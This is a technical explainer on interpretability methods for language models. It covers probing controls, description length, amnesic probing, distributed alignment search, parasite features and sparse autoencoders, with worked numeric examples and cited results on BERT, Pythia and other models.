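A better probe gives a closer estimate of the information in the representation. On this view, a probe that "learned the task" has measured that information more accurately.

One study compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the type of dependency link between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better in every language,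 but by at most 12%.

In Turkish, BERT scored 4.2% worse than fastText on parts of speech. But BERT's activation cannot contain less information about them than the fastText vector, because the activation determines the word, and the word determines the vector. The probes must have failed to extract all the information from BERT with the training data available. Pimentel and colleagues' experiment was therefore partly measuring how hard the information is to extract, and they urge researchers to define this difficulty more rigorously.

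Ease of extraction also matters for the model's own computation. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, but nobody can read it without the key. A model's next layer can perform only a limited computation, so it helps if earlier layers have put grammatical number into a form that layer can use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this by measuring information as how much an observer with given prior beliefs learns from a limited amount of data. Information in this sense can increase with processing, as it does when someone decrypts the book.

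### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) introduces a practical measure of how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know all the labels. If a simple rule links the activations to the labels, a short message is enough.

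In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each of the t₁ labels in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, and they repeat this until the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

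where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next.

The labels of 100 nouns, each singular or plural, can be encoded in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the probe then takes 0.5 bits per noun for the second block and 0.1 for the third, the total is 10 + 15 + 6 = 31 bits, compared with 100 bits without a probe. If the labels were arbitrary, the probe would learn more slowly, and the total might be 10 + 30 + 36 = 76 bits. After enough further training, both probes could reach the same accuracy, but the code length would still reflect how quickly each one learned.

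There is also a variational version, which counts the size of the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels yᵢ given the activations xᵢ. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used this kind of measure for their bit counts on BERT's checkpoints.

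Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Code lengths are for the online version and are in thousands of bits. Layer 0 holds the initial word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Code length, part of speech | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
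| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, probably because real tags can depend on context and random ones never do. Even so, the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones only 173,000. In 8 of 10 probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags, but this description length was always shorter for the real ones.

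The two controls rank ELMo's layers differently. Part-of-speech tags have the shortest code at layer 1, but selectivity is highest at layer 2. Both results can be right, since description length measures how easily a probe can predict the tags from any information, including word identity, while selectivity discounts what the probe can learn from word identity. The gap in code length between the random and real tasks is larger at layer 2, consistent with the selectivity result.

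Description length still depends on the type of probe and the training procedure. A probe that overfits its first few examples will assign low probabilities to the next labels, which can make the total code longer than sending the labels without a probe. Description length also doesn't show which property the probe has found. If another property correlates with the labels and is easy to extract, the code will be short because of that property.

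### Correlated properties

The subject usually comes early in an English sentence, so a probe trained to find subjects may partly be detecting position. A control that gives each word a random label would not expose this, because the labels have no connection with position. High selectivity only makes it unlikely that the probe scored well by memorising words, so Barez and colleagues claim too much when they write that it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

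A control for position needs to keep each position's usual mix of labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this by training control probes on label sequences swapped between examples. In a task with nested brackets, guessing from position alone was right 24.2% of the time. The control probes did no better, while the real probes reached 100%, so position could not explain their success.

When two properties coincide perfectly in the training data, a little algebra shows which of them a simple probe will follow. Suppose that grammatical number shifts the average activation m by +a for plural subjects and −a for singular ones, and that sentence length shifts it by +b for long sentences and −b for short ones. If every plural subject in the training set is in a long sentence and every singular one in a short sentence, the two classes have averages m + a + b and m − a − b. A probe that uses the difference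 between them has a weight vector in the direction a + b. Given a plural subject in a short sentence, its score relative to the midpoint is

(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The score is positive, and the answer correct, only if grammatical number shifts the activation more than length does. If |a| = 1 and |b| = 3, the score is −8 and the probe classifies the subject as singular. It has learned length, but it would still be perfectly accurate on test data with the same coincidence.

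Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, fit this account. For each of 663 pairs drawn from 37 text properties, a probe was trained on passages where the two properties always coincided and tested on passages where they conflicted. A single strength score for each property predicted which one the probe would follow in 96.5% of the pairs left out when the scores were calculated. The scores largely reflected how far a property shifted the average activation. Adding an instruction naming the intended property hardly changed which property the probe followed, but including training examples where the two conflicted did help.

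Probes can also be accurate for the wrong reasons on less artificial data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary concept probes with probes built deliberately to detect properties that merely accompany the concept. The ordinary probes were often accurate while relying heavily on such properties. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. These probes failed on some negated statements, even after training on the positive versions and on other negated examples, so they had probably learned something that only accompanied truth in the training data. The paper replies that such a probe still reveals information about truth, though indirectly. That is a fair point, but indirect information gives little support to the claim that the model has a feature for truth itself.

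One remedy is a stronger baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to check whether a model has seen test questions during training. It requires comparing the probe with the best classifier anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. For grammatical number, such a classifier might use the word's ending, its position and the sentence length. The baseline controls only for the surface differences that researchers think of.

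*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses an "encoding probe", which reverses the usual direction by predicting the activations from a list of properties, such as word identity and grammatical category. The researchers remove one property and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If removing grammatical category makes no difference while word identity remains, category adds nothing beyond the word itself, even if an ordinary probe decodes it easily. The result depends on how much of the activation each property explains, so a property with a small but important effect could look negligible.

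### Tests with nonsense words

Meaning is a particularly troublesome confound when probing for syntax. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "cat", a reader can guess which words belong together without analysing the structure, and a probe might also predict the structure from meaning alone. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They made these by replacing many of the words in annotated sentences with invented ones that had a suitable part of speech and ending, which left the dependency trees unchanged.

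One experiment tested two probes on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One was a parser-like probe, trained to make its whole predicted tree match the annotation. On nonsense sentences, the share of links it found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe on static word vectors with position information.

The other was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. Its score was the correlation between predicted and true distances in the tree, and the baseline was the most typical tree for a sentence of the same length, regardless of its words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour.

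These baselines do well because there are few trees to choose from. Five words can form only 125 trees if links have no direction or type, and some of these are far more common than others. If links have a direction and one of 36 types, there are over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the drop on nonsense words may come from the probes, which had learned to use meaning and could not do so at test time, so it does not show that the models lack syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but there were too few invented words for that. The models themselves may also process unfamiliar strings less well. BERT's remaining lead with the parser-like probe is some evidence that its activations represent structure without help from meaning.

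### Rare labels

If 1% of tokens have a property, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate. An informative probe can score lower. For example, if 100 of 10,000 tokens have the property, a probe that finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 120 others is 98.6% accurate.

| Measure | Always "no" | Informative probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Recall (share of real cases found) | 0% | 80% |
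| Precision (share of flagged cases that are real) | undefined | 40% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy (average over the two classes) | 50% | 89.4% |

Recall, F1 and balanced accuracy all show that the empty probe fails to detect the feature. Balanced accuracy still overstates the informative probe's performance, since 60% of that probe's flags are wrong. Some researchers test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples to avoid the problem, but this raises precision. With the same error rates, 98.5% of flagged tokens would be real cases in balanced data, compared with 40% in ordinary text.

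Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, needs the same correction when one label is rare. If the control task assigns that label just as rarely, a probe that always answers "no" is about 99% accurate on both tasks. Even a perfect probe then has a selectivity of only about one percentage point, so researchers should compute the difference from F1 or a similar measure instead.

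Description length can account for a label's rarity if one chooses the right baseline. Sending 10,000 yes/no labels takes 10,000 bits if both answers are equally likely, but only about 808 if the receiver knows that 1% are "yes". Against the first baseline, a probe that learned only the label's frequency would appear to achieve about twelvefold compression. Voita and Titov describe both baselines, but the compression figures in their results use the first, which is unsuitable for rare labels.

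Rare labels matter most for specific features, meaning those active on little text. Plural number occurs in nearly every paragraph, so even a crude measure gives an informative score. A construction that appears once in 10,000 tokens provides only ten positive examples in a test set of 100,000 tokens, and missing one of them lowers recall by ten percentage points. The ten examples may also share a few words or a topic, which the probe can learn instead of the construction. Accuracy makes every rare feature look easy to decode, while small samples can hide features the model does represent, so probing can overstate or understate how well a model represents specific features compared with general ones.

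According to *Excess Separability*, a failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. It shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at that point in the network. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats the problem as one of statistical power and calculates how detectable a property must be before a negative result is informative. *Representation in large language models* considers it strong, though revisable, evidence of absence if every probe that researchers try fails. Researchers can come close to meeting that condition for a common property, but they will often lack the examples to train even one good probe for a rare construction.

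### Properties the task does not need

A probe may pass every control described so far and still find a property the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One network was trained only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision, and another was trained on the same number of pairs of mixed tense. They then probed both networks for tense, using verbs the probe had not seen in training.

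For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Initial word vectors | Mixed tenses in training | Only past tense in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

The probe's score for tense was almost the same whether or not the task could use tense. Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, but some remained without them. The results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

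An artificial task gave the same result under tighter control. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information, perhaps because they had less room for it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image classifier, where a linear probe could recover the colour of clothing images even when the researchers had assigned the colours at random.

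Ravichander and colleagues used small networks that predate today's language models, and their selection by tense was imperfect because the automatic labels matched the original annotation only 89% of the time. Their test is also hard to repeat on a language model. Predicting the next word sometimes requires knowing the subject's number, so one cannot make number irrelevant without changing the language. A more direct way to test whether a model uses the particular encoding a probe found is to remove that encoding and see whether the model's performance drops.

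### Whether easy extraction predicts later use

How easily a feature can be extracted may still predict whether a model will rely on it when learning a new task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models, which means they trained existing models further for a particular task. The models learned to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using data in which a superficial property also usually predicted the right answer.

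In one data set, the target property was correct subject-verb agreement and the superficial one was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is ungrammatical and has only the superficial property, so it is a counterexample to using that property as a shortcut. The researchers began with 2,000 examples in which the properties always coincided, then replaced between 0 and 50% of them with such counterexamples. They recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model reached an F1 score above 0.99. They did this for 20 pairs of properties involving agreement, filler-gap dependencies and words such as "ever" that usually need a negation.

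Relative extractability was measured as the description length of the superficial property divided by that of the target, so a high value means the target is comparatively easy to extract. If extractability guides learning, models should need fewer counterexamples when this value is high, and the rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed should be negative. It was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the superficial property, models tended to adopt the target even without counterexamples.

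This gives probing results a practical meaning, because what matters is how easily a model can extract a feature compared with competing features. It also explains how a model can contain the right grammatical information and still follow a shortcut. But Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish a causal link. They also measured extractability by description length, which they computed by training the whole model instead of a probe on frozen activations. Because this is itself a kind of fine-tuning, the correlation is less surprising than it would be with an ordinary probe. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias when models learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

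*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) took versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned them on examples that fit both a linguistic rule and a surface rule. The models learned linguistic features early, but needed far more pretraining data before they preferred those features to surface cues.

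## How changing activations tests whether a feature is used

To find out whether a model relies on an encoding that a probe has found, researchers change the activation during a run and measure how the predictions change. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes something. Researchers can remove single units, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues do with units they located using BLiMP. They can also remove a direction a of length 1 by subtracting the activation's component along it:

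h′ = h − (h·a)a

With h = (1, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the component h·a is 2.2, so subtracting 2.2a from h gives h′ = (−0.32, 0.24). Now h′·a is zero, as it would be for any starting activation, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell singular from plural. If the model then makes more agreement errors, it probably relied on the direction. But almost any damage to an activation can cause errors, so the increase is weak evidence until researchers compare it with the effect of removing something irrelevant.

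Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. It needs a minimal pair of grammatical sentences with different continuations, such as "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". The researcher runs the plural sentence, stores the activation of "authors" at some layer, and then runs the singular sentence with the stored activation in place of the one for "author". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", whatever differs between the two activations is enough to change the verb. Repeating this for every layer and token shows which tokens carry the relevant information at each layer. If the plural sentence had a different noun, however, the patch would also carry over that noun's meaning. Isolating number requires patching only part of the activation.

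### Erasing a property with amnesic probing

Removing the direction one probe uses often leaves a property decodable, because a new probe can find it along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed every direction it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until a probe could do no better than guess the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

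One control removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. If accuracy then recovers, losing the property can explain the drop.

These are the results at BERT's last layer when the input included the word to be predicted. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

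| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
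| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well above chance, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09). That correlation is weak evidence because there were only six properties and the number of removed directions varied widely. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model can encode a property without using it at that point.

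It holds less clearly when BERT has to guess a hidden word, as it did in training. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. Removing information about part of speech, divided into 12 classes, mostly affected function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged.

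Removing a property also sometimes did the most damage in layers other than those where it was easiest to decode. When words were hidden from BERT, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decoded it accurately only towards the end of the network. Later layers could sometimes rebuild the removed information. When BERT could see the words, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. The method erases only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may recover the property from what remains.

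The largest effects in the table are hard to interpret. BERT's activations have only 768 units, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything. Even with the correct labels restored, word accuracy after removing dependency links recovered only to 74%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average activation of all the other labels to the average for that label. These are their word accuracies, in percent:

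| Property | Repeated projection | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With repeated projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those experiments provide no evidence that BERT used them. With mean projection and with LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. BERT therefore did use these properties, but much less than the 2020 figures suggested. Removing dependency links caused a drop of about 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original study. The 2025 study did not retest phrase boundaries.

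### Distributed alignment search

Amnesic probing starts from directions that predict a label and then checks their effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, chooses a direction by its effect from the start. It uses the same kind of sentence pair as activation patching. The base sentence is the one the model runs on, and the source sentence supplies the new value. Let b and s be their activations at a chosen layer and token, and let a be a direction of length 1. The edit is

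b′ = b + ((s − b)·a)a

Suppose that a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1). Then:

- s − b = (2, −3)
- (s − b)·a = 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2
- b′ = (1, 2) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.28, 1.04)

The edit changes the value along a from the base activation's 2.2 to the source activation's 1. In the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the edited activation keeps the base's value of −0.4. Ordinary patching would have replaced all of b with the source activation, (3, −1).

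Training begins with a random a. For each pair, the model runs on the base sentence with the edited activation, and the loss is the surprisal of the word that should follow the source sentence:

L(a) = −Σ log P(source's next word | base sentence, with b′ in place of b)

Gradient descent changes only the direction a, while the model's parameters stay frozen. The researchers then test the learned direction on new pairs. If copying a single value from the plural sentence makes the model continue "The author near the senators" with "are", that value may be the model's marker for plural.

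The general version of DAS rotates the whole activation space and swaps several coordinates at once. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended it so that training also determines how many coordinates to swap. Many linguistic studies use a single direction. For example, *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) uses one to test whether questions share a mechanism with other constructions that displace a phrase.

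A successful swap doesn't prove what the direction represents. The original DAS study found representations that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, but these decomposed into representations of word identity.

### CausalGym: comparing the methods

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of choosing the direction a on 29 English tasks. Four tasks concern agreement, and seven concern words that need something earlier in the sentence to permit them, as "any" needs a negation. Eight concern long-distance dependencies, and the other ten concern sentences that readers easily misparse and clauses that require a continuation. The paper used nine models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a 2023 family of open models. Each task had 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

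They measured an edit's effect by how far it shifts the odds between the two continuations. If P is the model's probability before the edit and P′ the probability after it, the measure is

log [ P(base word) / P(source word) × P′(source word) / P′(base word) ]

For example, if "is" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the result is log(6 × 5), or about 3.4. An edit with no effect scores 0. For each layer, the researchers took the token position with the largest average effect, then averaged these effects over layers.

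DAS can learn to exploit the output in ways that have nothing to do with grammar, so they also built control tasks. These keep the sentence pairs but replace the two continuations with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. These are the averages for the largest model:

| How the method chooses a | Effect | Selectivity |
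|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Difference between two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but probes were more selective in all models with at least 160 million parameters. A probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because the edit sometimes shifts the arbitrary words slightly in the wrong direction. Higher selectivity doesn't prove that probes find better features, because a probe isn't trained on the continuations. It can't adapt to "dog" and "give", so a low control score is almost guaranteed. DAS trains a new direction for the control task, and its low selectivity shows that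 it can produce most of its effect even for mappings the model never learned.

A comparison with ordinary patching supports the same conclusion. In the smallest model, copying a single number from the activation with DAS had an average effect of 3.94, while replacing the whole activation, which might be expected to have at least as much effect, averaged 1.40. On one task, the model had to choose "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "never" after the same sentence beginning with "The". It was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and patching the whole activation scored 0.10. DAS still scored 5.50, so the direction it found can hardly be a mechanism the model uses to solve the task.

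Arora and colleagues also applied the methods to checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model. On a task that requires "any" after a negated subject, the effect at step 1,000 was concentrated at the word that differs between the two sentences ("No" or "The") and at the main verb, the last word before the prediction. The auxiliary verb became important in the middle layers by step 2,000, and the word "that" by step 3,000. On a filler-gap task, the mechanism first used the question word, the determiner after it and the final token, and after step 10,000 it also used the main verb. The model seems to learn to pass information directly from the earlier word to the prediction, and later to pass it through words in between. Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms emerge in discrete stages, though with so few checkpoints a fast but gradual change could look the same. DAS had some effect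 even before training, so its effect alone can't show when a feature appears. Probes found that similar positions mattered, which makes the result more credible.

### Edits outside the normal range

Interventions can create activations that no sentence would produce. For example, suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Coordinate patching that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that coordinate patching must eventually leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also measure how activations diverge from the natural range under DAS, under edits that add the difference between two class averages, and after reconstruction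 by a sparse autoencoder.

Some departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the direction of the change. Others activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three hidden units:

r₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

r₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

r₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is positive and to class B otherwise. An experimenter tries to change an input's class from B to A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to its activations.

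| Input | Activation h | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The edit changes the output to A as intended, but only because of r₃, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who checked only the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had activated the mechanism the network normally uses to recognise an A.

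Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps each edited activation close to the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions learned with the penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. Keeping edited activations closer to the natural range makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out.

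### Alignments flexible enough to fit any network

DAS assumes that a feature corresponds to one or a few directions. Replacing the rotation with any reversible function φ removes this assumption. The researcher computes φ(b) and φ(s), copies some coordinates of φ(s) into φ(b), and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of edits after which the network's output matches that of a hypothesised algorithm after the same change. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

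*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on φ, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. In that case, we couldn't learn anything about the network from a perfect score. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. Roughly, φ can then recover the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and map the result to an activation that makes the network do the same.

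Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem too. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map φ, the researchers reached near-perfect accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. With a linear φ, the score for the largest of these models rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot justify that intuition formally. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

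Sutter and colleagues themselves offer one answer to the dilemma. The theorem shows that a perfect φ exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned non-linear map failed on the test set. Testing alignment maps on unseen words is therefore a useful check, and it also helps to expose memorisation by probes.

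Another possible answer is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that language models encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This is limited support, since researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

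### Linear edits that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. Imagine an activation whose first coordinate records the subject's gender and whose second controls the verb, with positive values leading to a plural verb. Later layers ignore the first coordinate when they choose the verb. Let "man" have the activation (−1, −0.5) and "woman" (1, −0.5), so that both take a singular verb. With a = (1, 1)/√2, the DAS formula gives

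b′ = (−1, −0.5) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.5)

The second coordinate is now positive, so the model predicts a plural verb. The edit makes gender appear to control verb number because the direction *a* lies halfway between one that distinguishes the sentences and one that changes the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a parasite feature. In *Parasite Features*, they looked for one in Pythia-1B by training edits on a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Ordinary DAS had some effect but didn't consistently align gender with verb number. The edits worked strongly across layers when a linear transformation of two coordinates was added after the rotation. This transformation can amplify a small difference in gender enough to change the verb. They prove that such a transformation exists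 whenever the two directions exist and the activations are separated clearly enough along them, and that under stricter conditions a rotation alone is sufficient.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in 2023, in which an edit combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an edit can use a direction that later layers ignore without being misleading, since a genuine feature may lie partly along such a direction. Sutter and colleagues' example avoids this objection. Gender may well be a real feature with other uses in the model, but the edit is still misleading because of its connection to verb number.

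The geometry of the edits can reveal parasites. Sutter and colleagues moved test activations to many points in the learned two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's predictions. For the invented rule, gender separated the sentences along one diagonal, while the predicted verb changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model predicted singular and plural verbs.

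No linguist would propose the invented rule, so it is unlikely to mislead anyone. A parasite is more likely to mislead researchers when the hypothesis is plausible. A published benchmark had suggested that models might add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one, and Sutter and colleagues found edits in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control that variable. But the edits had the geometry of a parasite. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that addition hardly depended on them. Ablation isn't conclusive here either, because the rest of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

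## How sparse autoencoders find features without labels

Unlike probing and DAS, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance or find examples that differ in it. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of latents, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers work out afterwards what each latent responds to. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* brought the method to language models as a way to undo superposition.

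### Encoder, top-k step and decoder

The list of latents is usually 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, according to Zhang and colleagues. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write the common top-k version as

z = TopK(max(0, W(h − μ − b) + c))

ĥ = μ + b + Dz

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts the average activation μ and a learned offset b from the activation h, then multiplies by the matrix W, which has one row per latent, and adds a second offset c. The top-k step keeps the k largest positive values and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder. Column j of D is the direction that latent j contributes, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of at most k directions plus a constant. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average of

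L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

over millions of tokens, while the language model stays frozen.

The three directions from the earlier superposition example, (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), can serve as both the rows of W and the columns of D, with μ and the offsets at zero. The encoder produces the same readings as before. If only the first feature is active, the top-k step keeps its reading of 1, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. If the first two are active together, their readings are ½ each, so with k = 2 the decoder returns half of h, a squared error of ¼. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but double the output in the first, so the best weights depend on how often each combination occurs.

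Earlier autoencoders had no top-k step and added a penalty to the loss instead:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active. If a single latent with value 1 would rebuild an activation perfectly, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. BatchTopK limits the total across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns thresholds below which latents are set to zero.

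Sparsity also influences which features an autoencoder finds. Suppose a model marks determiners with a direction u and the word "the" with a perpendicular direction v, so that the activation of "the" is u + v. Two latents, one for each direction, can reconstruct this activation, but a single latent along u + v does so equally well and allows another latent to be active for something else. If training creates that single latent, the latent for determiners may respond to every determiner except "the", a problem known as feature absorption. An autoencoder can therefore contain more word-specific latents than the model has word-specific features.

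### Describing the latents

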